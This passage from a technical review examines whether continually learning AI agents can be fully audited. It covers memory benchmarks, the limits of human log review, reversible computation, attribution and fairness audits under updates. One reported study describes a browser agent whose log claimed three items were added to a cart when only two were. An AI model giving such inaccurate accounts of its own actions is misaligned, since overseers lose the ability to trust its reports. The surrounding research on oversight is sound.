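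Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets in June 2026 and found none that evaluates the complete chain of provenance. They built their collection by following citations from 15 starting works, and no independent second coder checked their ratings, so they may have missed something. Several tests have appeared since then, but none of them covers the whole chain either. DerivAudit covers the step from sources to memories, BEMULA covers deletion, and the study by Xu and colleagues covers use. LEDGER's tests check whether a deleted value reached the model as well as whether the answer repeated it.

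Research on the systems themselves is similarly lopsided. Ding and colleagues counted how many of the 435 works in their survey deal with each operation on stored information, and a work can count towards more than one operation.

| Operation | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62% |
| Writing | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rollback | 27 | 6% |

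The gap may be closing slowly. None of the works from before 2025 offers rollback, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026.

### AOEP-v0: scoring the records as well as the answers

Ding and colleagues also designed a broader test, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, and tried out its first version, AOEP-v0. It works as follows:

1. A test program sends the memory a stream of events, one at a time. For example, a user gives a billing address, a restart repeats the same entry, and the user asks for the address to be deleted. Each event has an identifier that exposes duplicates, links to any events it replaces or contradicts, and a trust level for its source. It also has a "permission epoch", a counter that goes up whenever permissions change.
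2. At the end, the program asks neutral questions that don't hint at the right answers.
3. From the replies, it assembles a snapshot of the memory's state: what the memory deleted or rolled back, which conflicts are still open, and which permissions are in force.
4. Ordinary software, with no language model as judge, checks the snapshot and produces two scores. One counts duties the memory fulfilled, such as recording a deletion or blocking a task whose permission had lapsed. The other counts leaks it avoided, such as revealing a deleted value.

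The scores have to be separate because a system that stores nothing can't leak anything. The pilot used nine short scenarios, and a seven-billion-parameter model generated the answers for all the ordinary memories.

| System | Duties fulfilled (of 15) | Leak checks passed (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Text of all events, with any of three retrieval methods | 7 | 40 |
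| Imitation of Mem0, which extracts facts | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 itself, run locally | 3 | 36 |

The reference program follows the protocol's own rules, so its perfect score shows only that a system can fulfil all the duties. The three text stores fulfilled the duties that a model can carry out by reading the text, such as reporting whether the user had deleted a value. They failed those that require a running record, such as stating the current permission epoch. The memories that extract facts did worse because extraction discarded the links and labels attached to each event. Changing the model didn't help, as four models with three to eight billion weights fulfilled at most seven duties with the full text in context.

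The pilot doesn't show whether these failures are hard to fix. None of the ordinary memories had fields for permission epochs, deletions or trust levels, so they could hardly have passed the checks that depend on them. Ding and colleagues say the necessary next experiment is to add those fields to a memory that extracts facts and run the scenarios again. If the scores rise, the problem was missing fields; if not, extraction itself may be losing information that the fields can't restore. The pilot also didn't measure how much work it takes to recover from a bad memory.

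AOEP-v0 can't replace the reviewer's own tests. It builds its snapshot from the system's replies, so it could miss a deleted address that survives in a backup. Its checks also don't include altering the log or removing a cited memory.

### Records that nobody can read in time

A reviewer can hold someone to account only after finding the relevant records and understanding them. *SearchAuditor* (2026) reports that a failed run by a search agent averages 65,100 tokens, which would take more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. Six people would have to read full time to keep up with the agent from the earlier storage estimate, which logs a million tokens a day.

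*SearchAuditor* used a language model to mark suspicious passages for people to check, on the grounds that unaided reading was too slow. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), seven experts each spent over 300 hours reading and labelling runs.

Even careful readers disagree about where an agent made mistakes. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three trained annotators looked for mistakes in individual steps of 50 failed runs, and their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When annotators in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) judged only whether a run had completed its task, agreement was 0.77 to 0.88. The two studies used different agents and tasks, but their results suggest that finding the step where an agent went wrong, as an audit usually must, is harder than seeing that it failed.

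Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people check an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was supervising. In another task, a participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

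The researchers then designed a clearer display and tested it with twelve people. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The researchers warn of an "illusion of accountability". The groups were small, but the result is a reason not to judge an audit tool by its users' confidence.

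Better displays help people find specific information. In a study of eight people, *AgentGUI* (2026) raised the share of correct answers to questions about a run from 80% to 93%. Those participants knew what to look for, but a reviewer searching for an unknown error doesn't. Few people try to read everything. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers said they relied on spot-checking and rules of thumb for oversight.

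Unchecked memories also accumulate. *Autonomous Research Agents*, another survey, published in August (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), calls this "audit debt". A lesson may have been sound when the agent stored it, but the agent then reuses it in new conditions, usually without anyone checking that it still holds. If the release assistant saved 20 lessons a day and its team could check five, 3,750 unchecked lessons would build up in a year of 250 working days. The survey found that reviewers often lack the material to catch up. Of 24 research systems, 20 had published code, but only nine had the published random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run.

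A team that can't read every entry can work out how likely its spot checks are to catch an error. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer has to read 299 randomly chosen entries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If the reviewer recognises only half the errors, the number rises to 598. The team can measure this recognition rate by planting known errors in a copy of the log and counting how many the reviewer finds. Random checks are likely to miss a single disastrous entry, so someone should read every record behind an action that the team couldn't undo.

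## Whether learning and full auditability conflict in principle

More reviewers, more storage and better tools could remove many of the obstacles described so far, but some might remain even with unlimited resources. Which ones remain depends on what "full auditability" means, and people who argue about it often use different definitions.

| Meaning | What a reviewer could do | Why learning might prevent it |
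|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Rebuild the system exactly as it was on any date | Learning compresses experience, and compression loses history |
| Attribution | State how much each source contributed to an outcome | Sources share influence, so there may be no unique answer |
| Understanding | Explain why the system behaves as it does | A perfect copy of an opaque model is just as opaque |
| Continued approval | Rely on an old approval after the system has changed | The next version may behave differently |

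### Reconstruction: what a summary loses and a log keeps

The argument that learning destroys history is a counting argument. A summary of b bits can take at most 2^b values, so if more than 2^b histories are possible, at least two of them must produce the same summary. MutMem, for example, rounds a note's weight to thousandths between 0.1 and 3.0, which allows 2,901 values. Twelve outcomes, each a success or a failure, can form 4,096 different sequences, so some of those sequences must share a weight, whatever update rule the software uses. Each further outcome doubles the number of possible histories, so a summary that distinguished them all would have to grow by one bit per outcome and would be no shorter than a log of the outcomes.

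Losing information also seems to be part of learning well. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, write that "optimization necessarily discards information", because ideal training would lead every starting point to the same best solution. MacKay, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Reversible Recurrent Neural Networks*, built networks that could not discard anything. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state, from which all earlier states had to be recoverable. For the trivial task of repeating the item just read, an ordinary network only has to hold that item, but the reversible networks had to hold the whole sequence, and those with limited capacity failed.

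However, these results limit only what the learner itself can hold, and the surrounding software can keep the rest in a log. Suppose we add random choices R_t to the update rule from the first section, so that S_t = U(S_{t−1}, D_t, R_t). A reviewer who has the starting state S_0, the procedure U, and every input and random choice can compute each later state in turn, up to any date. This works even if the learner has since forgotten everything it knew on that date. The log records what reached the learner, so the outside world doesn't have to be predictable. If the timing of a graphics processor affects the rounding, the log has to record that too.

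A complete log also keeps old memories readable after a network changes how it turns text into numbers, because a reviewer can rebuild the old network and use it to read the old entries.

Both groups made their systems reversible by storing what the learner discarded. Maclaurin and colleagues trained with momentum, a running average of earlier corrections that shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9, each number loses about 0.15 bits per step. Storing only those bits takes about 200 times less memory than storing every intermediate state, although running training backwards also requires the original data. MacKay and colleagues found that, in the ideal case, the network stores as many bits externally as it forgets. With this external storage, their networks performed about as well as ordinary ones on one language-modelling test and slightly worse on another.

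### What it costs to keep the history

Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, proved that any computation can be made reversible, including any learning algorithm that runs on a computer. The construction has three stages:

1. The machine runs the computation and writes a record of each step on a history tape, with enough detail to undo the step.
2. It copies the result onto a separate tape.
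3. It runs the computation backwards, which clears the history tape and restores the input.

This takes about twice as many steps as the ordinary computation, and the history tape needs one record per step. For long computations, Bennett suggested working in segments and clearing the history after each one. A computation with n steps and s units of memory then needs less than about 2√(ns) units of temporary storage. With a million steps and 100 units of memory, that is 20,000 units instead of a million. With this method, the machine carries out each step four times, twice forwards and twice backwards.

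In 1989 Bennett applied the same idea recursively, to segments within segments. For a computation that takes T steps and S units of memory, this version takes space proportional to S log T and time proportional to S × T^1.58. Using more space can bring the exponent as close to 1 as desired.

*The Exact Growth Rate of Space-Optimal Reversible Pebbling on Chains* (Yokoyama, September 2026) proves that Bennett's strategy is not the fastest possible when space is at its minimum. The proof uses a game in which a pebble on a stage of the computation means that the machine currently holds that stage's result. The player may add or remove a pebble only on the first stage or on a stage directly after one that has a pebble, and must finish with a single pebble on the last stage. With four pebbles and eight stages, Bennett's strategy takes 27 moves, but 25 are enough. For long chains of n stages with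 as few pebbles as possible, the minimum number of moves grows as n^1.33, compared with n^1.58 for Bennett's strategy.

These bounds apply to machines that cannot simply erase anything. An auditor's computer can delete temporary copies, which makes the job easier. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes how to visit every past state of a deterministic training run in reverse order. The method divides the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then divides each segment in the same way. For T updates, it stores on the order of k log_k T states and repeats about T log_k T updates. With a million updates and k = 10, that is roughly 60 saved states and six million repeated updates. If each state takes 80 GB, as for the model with 8 billion weights discussed earlier, the saved states take about 5 TB. Saving every state would take 80,000 TB.

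Reconstruction therefore doesn't conflict with learning in principle, as long as someone keeps the inputs. Bennett's machine can safely clear its history at the end only because it still has the input and could produce the history again. A learner that throws away its inputs can't safely clear its history. A lawful deletion can also make a past state impossible to rebuild if that state depended on the deleted data.

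### Do good learners need records anyway?

Some theorems seem to support a stronger claim, that a learner must keep a record of its past to avoid forgetting. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, call a continual learner optimal if, after each task, it still meets a chosen standard on every task so far. They prove that, under certain conditions, an optimal learner must have "perfect memory".

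Suppose a learner has a single weight, its estimate of how long the database tests take, and the estimate must be within 10 minutes of every run. A 30-minute run allows estimates from 20 to 40, and a 45-minute run allows estimates from 35 to 55. Only estimates from 35 to 40 satisfy both. If the learner stores just its current estimate, say 39, it can't safely adjust when the next run takes 27 minutes. It needs the range from 35 to 40 to determine that the new estimate must be between 35 and 37.

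Perfect memory in this theorem means knowing which solutions are still allowed, or at least one from each group of equivalent solutions. An auditor needs much more than this, because the range from 35 to 40 doesn't show which run came first, who reported it, or whether there was also a 38-minute run. Knoblauch and colleagues require an optimal learner to respond in the same way to two sets of data that allow the same solutions. An auditor then can't tell from the learner's state which set it was given, so a learner can have perfect memory in this sense without any provenance.

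The theorem also assumes that the learner may face a very wide range of tasks. If every run in the example were guaranteed to take between 30 and 45 minutes, the learner could use 37 and store nothing else.

Knoblauch and colleagues also show that optimal continual learning is generally NP-hard, which means no known efficient method solves every case. One of their examples is a linear model that must stay within a fixed error on every data point. That example is less convincing if the learner keeps all the data, because finding suitable weights is then a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. The researchers do give a practical reason to keep old examples, arguing that their results explain why rehearsal tends to prevent forgetting better than methods that only discourage changes to the weights.

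Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, measured the necessary memory in bits. Their learner goes through a series of tasks once and must end up with an error of at most ε on each of them. It can draw as many examples as it likes from the current task, but it takes only its limited memory on to the next. They constructed families of labelling rules for which a learner facing k + 1 tasks needs on the order of

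k × d × b / ε bits

Here b is the number of bits in one example, and d measures how flexible the rules are. The family's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way, is 2d. The memory grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so for these families one learner for a hundred tasks saves little memory compared with a hundred separate learners.

The proof relies on the learner not knowing which details will matter. In a simplified version, all the examples in the first k tasks have the label 1. The last task contains examples with the label 0 that relate to only one of the earlier tasks. The learner can't know in advance which one, so it has to keep details from all of them. An agent that summarises a conversation before anyone has asked a question has much the same problem.

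Going through the tasks repeatedly reduces the memory needed. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that makes c passes and uses about (k/ε)^(2/c) × d × b bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 tasks and an error of 1%, the bound for a single pass is on the order of 10,000 × d × b. Four passes reduce this to about 100 × d × b, and 37 passes bring it close to what a single task requires.

This is a reason to keep an archive, because a learner can usually go back to old tasks only if someone has kept the material. But the archive need only contain examples and their labels, not dates, sources or the reasons for each change. The lower bound also comes from families of rules built to be hard, and real tasks may have more structure that a learner can exploit.

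### Attribution: two notes with the same content

Suppose notes 21 and 34 both state that the database tests take an hour. The release assistant allows an hour if it sees either note, and ten minutes if it sees neither.

| Notes in the context | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 minutes |
| Only note 21 | 60 minutes |
| Only note 34 | 60 minutes |
| Both | 60 minutes |

The assistant has both notes and allows an hour. If a reviewer removes only note 21 or only note 34, the assistant still allows an hour, although together the notes account for all 50 extra minutes. The reviewer could divide the credit between them in several ways.

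| Method | Note 21 | Note 34 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each note from the full set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add each note to an empty context | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Add the notes in the order they were written | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Average over every possible order | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The last method is the Shapley value, from game theory. It is arguably the fairest, because the shares add up to the total effect and identical notes get equal shares. But if someone makes another copy of note 34, note 21's share falls from 25 minutes to about 17, even though neither note 21 nor the plan has changed.

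Better records can't settle which method is right. The reviewer already knows what the assistant would do in all four cases, and the methods differ only in how they divide the effect. The problem can arise without learning, since the assistant in this example follows a fixed rule. But learning makes such cases more common, because a system that generalises draws on many overlapping examples.

So if full attribution means giving every source a single correct share, many systems cannot provide it, whether or not they learn. More specific questions still have definite answers. Removing note 21 alone would not have changed the plan, but removing every note that gave the longer duration would have. A reviewer could in principle report the outcome for every combination of notes, but 20 notes have more than a million combinations.

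### Understanding: rebuilding a model doesn't explain it

A reviewer who rebuilds a language model as it was in March can run removal tests on the copy like those described earlier. But the copy is still billions of numbers that are hard to interpret, and it doesn't include a description of the model's reasoning that a person could follow. Each update may also make any previous description out of date.

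One response is to fix the terms of the explanation and let the rest of the system learn. Cho, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tree of Concepts*, tried this in April with models that predict medical outcomes from tables of patient data. Their method works as follows:

1. The software trains a small decision tree on early data. Each path through the tree is a rule made up of at most four tests, such as whether a patient's age or blood pressure is above some value.
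2. It freezes the tree. Each rule is now a "concept" whose meaning can't change.
3. A small neural network learns to predict which rule applies to each patient.
4. A final layer learns to predict the outcome from the network's probabilities for the rules.
5. As new groups of patients arrive, the software updates the network and the final layer, with rehearsal on stored patients.

Cho and colleagues compared it with an ordinary decision tree and with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many trees and is much harder to read. All three used rehearsal. The scores below are averages for earlier groups of patients and for the group the model had just learned. Higher is better, and scores from different data sets aren't comparable.

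| Data | Decision tree: earlier / current | XGBoost: earlier / current | Tree of Concepts: earlier / current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, by age | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Diabetes, by age | 0.35 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.63 |
| Deaths in intensive care, by year | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.82 |
| Deaths in intensive care, by age | 0.58 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.80 |

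Tree of Concepts did at least as well as XGBoost every time, but most of the differences are about as large as the standard error of 0.02. The results are therefore better evidence that fixed concepts needn't reduce accuracy than that they improve it.

Freezing the tree helped. Building a new tree for each group of patients lowered the score on earlier groups from 0.80 to 0.73 for heart disease and from 0.59 to 0.49 for diabetes. Rehearsal mattered even more. Without it, the score on earlier intensive-care patients fell from 0.78 to 0.57, well below the 0.72 that XGBoost scored without rehearsal. The method's advantage therefore depends on keeping old patient data, which privacy rules may not allow.

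The explanations can also be wrong, even though the rules are frozen. The network's top rule matched the one that applied to the patient in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the data. In the rest, a clinician who took the top rule as the explanation would see a rule that the patient doesn't satisfy. The network had low confidence in most of these cases, so a warning could catch many of the errors. The final layer also receives the probabilities for all the rules, so the network could pass on information that the top rule doesn't express.

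The heart disease test is particularly small. It had 180 training patients, and each rule had to cover at least 50 training cases, so the tree can't have had more than three rules. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether clinicians find the explanations easier to understand, that the concepts are only as good as the first tree, and that the method requires the same columns of data throughout. If a hospital introduced a new kind of blood test, the frozen rules couldn't use it.

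Tree of Concepts shows that a system can keep learning and still give explanations in stable terms, but it does this by limiting what can change. A system that forms new concepts as it learns would need new explanations for them, and a reviewer would have to learn the new terms. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but a fixed set of rules doesn't solve the problem of explaining new concepts. Tree of Concepts also uses only a few rules about patients, while a language model covers a far wider range of subjects.

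### Continued approval: what can carry over to the next version

Suppose a reviewer tests a model on 10,000 cases and approves it. An update could leave all 10,000 answers unchanged and still change others. Unless updates are limited, a test of the current version can't guarantee anything about the next one. This is the clearest conflict of the four, and better logs don't resolve it. The owner has to limit the updates or test each new version.

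*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, January 2026) examines what an auditor can guarantee when the owner states the limits in advance. It focuses on statistical parity, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive decision. If a bank's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points.

The auditor receives a sample of the current model's decisions and a description of every model that the owner might switch to, but doesn't need to know what kind of model the current one is. In a weak audit, the auditor finds one permitted replacement whose gap is as close as possible to the current gap. In a strong audit, the auditor finds all the permitted replacements that preserve the current gap. Only a strong audit lets the owner choose among updates without checking the gap again.

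For a finite set F of permitted models, a weak audit needs on the order of

(18/ε²) × ln(8|F|/δ) decisions

where ε is the allowed error, δ is the chance that the audit fails, and |F| is the number of models in the set. With 1,000 permitted models, an error of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 86,000 decisions. With a million models it gives about 136,000, so a much larger set of updates requires only moderately more data. Measuring the gap of one finished model with the same precision takes about 7,000 decisions by a standard statistical bound, so for a single number like this, testing each new version is often the easier option.

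For infinite sets of models, the number of decisions an audit needs depends on how many different patterns of treatment the models can produce across the two groups. If the VC dimension is infinite, Ajarra and Basu prove that neither kind of audit is possible, because such models can fit any finite sample and still behave differently elsewhere. Ajarra and Basu note that a real neural network has a finite VC dimension because it has a fixed number of weights. An audit is therefore possible in principle, but it may need so many decisions that the guarantee is of little use.

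In their experiments, Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple model with either a small neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They sampled a limited number of models of each kind because checking all of them was impractical. With 1,000 decisions, the error in the estimated gap was 0.023 on criminal-justice data and 0.008 on student data. These tests support the method for small models, but Ajarra and Basu leave language models to future work.

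The guarantee also covers only the property the auditor chose, and only for people like those in the sample. Suppose a model approves 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and its replacement approves the other 50 in each group. The gap in approval rates is zero both times, so the replacement passes, although all 200 people now get the opposite decision. An auditor who cares about individual decisions would have to include them in the audit from the start, which leaves the owner less freedom to change the model.

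The release assistant could have a change plan like those the FDA authorises for medical devices. Its team might approve in advance any change to a recorded test duration, as long as ordinary software still prevents the assistant from publishing a release without a person's permission. The team's approval of that limit would remain valid whatever the assistant learned about the tests, but it wouldn't show that the assistant's schedules were still good.
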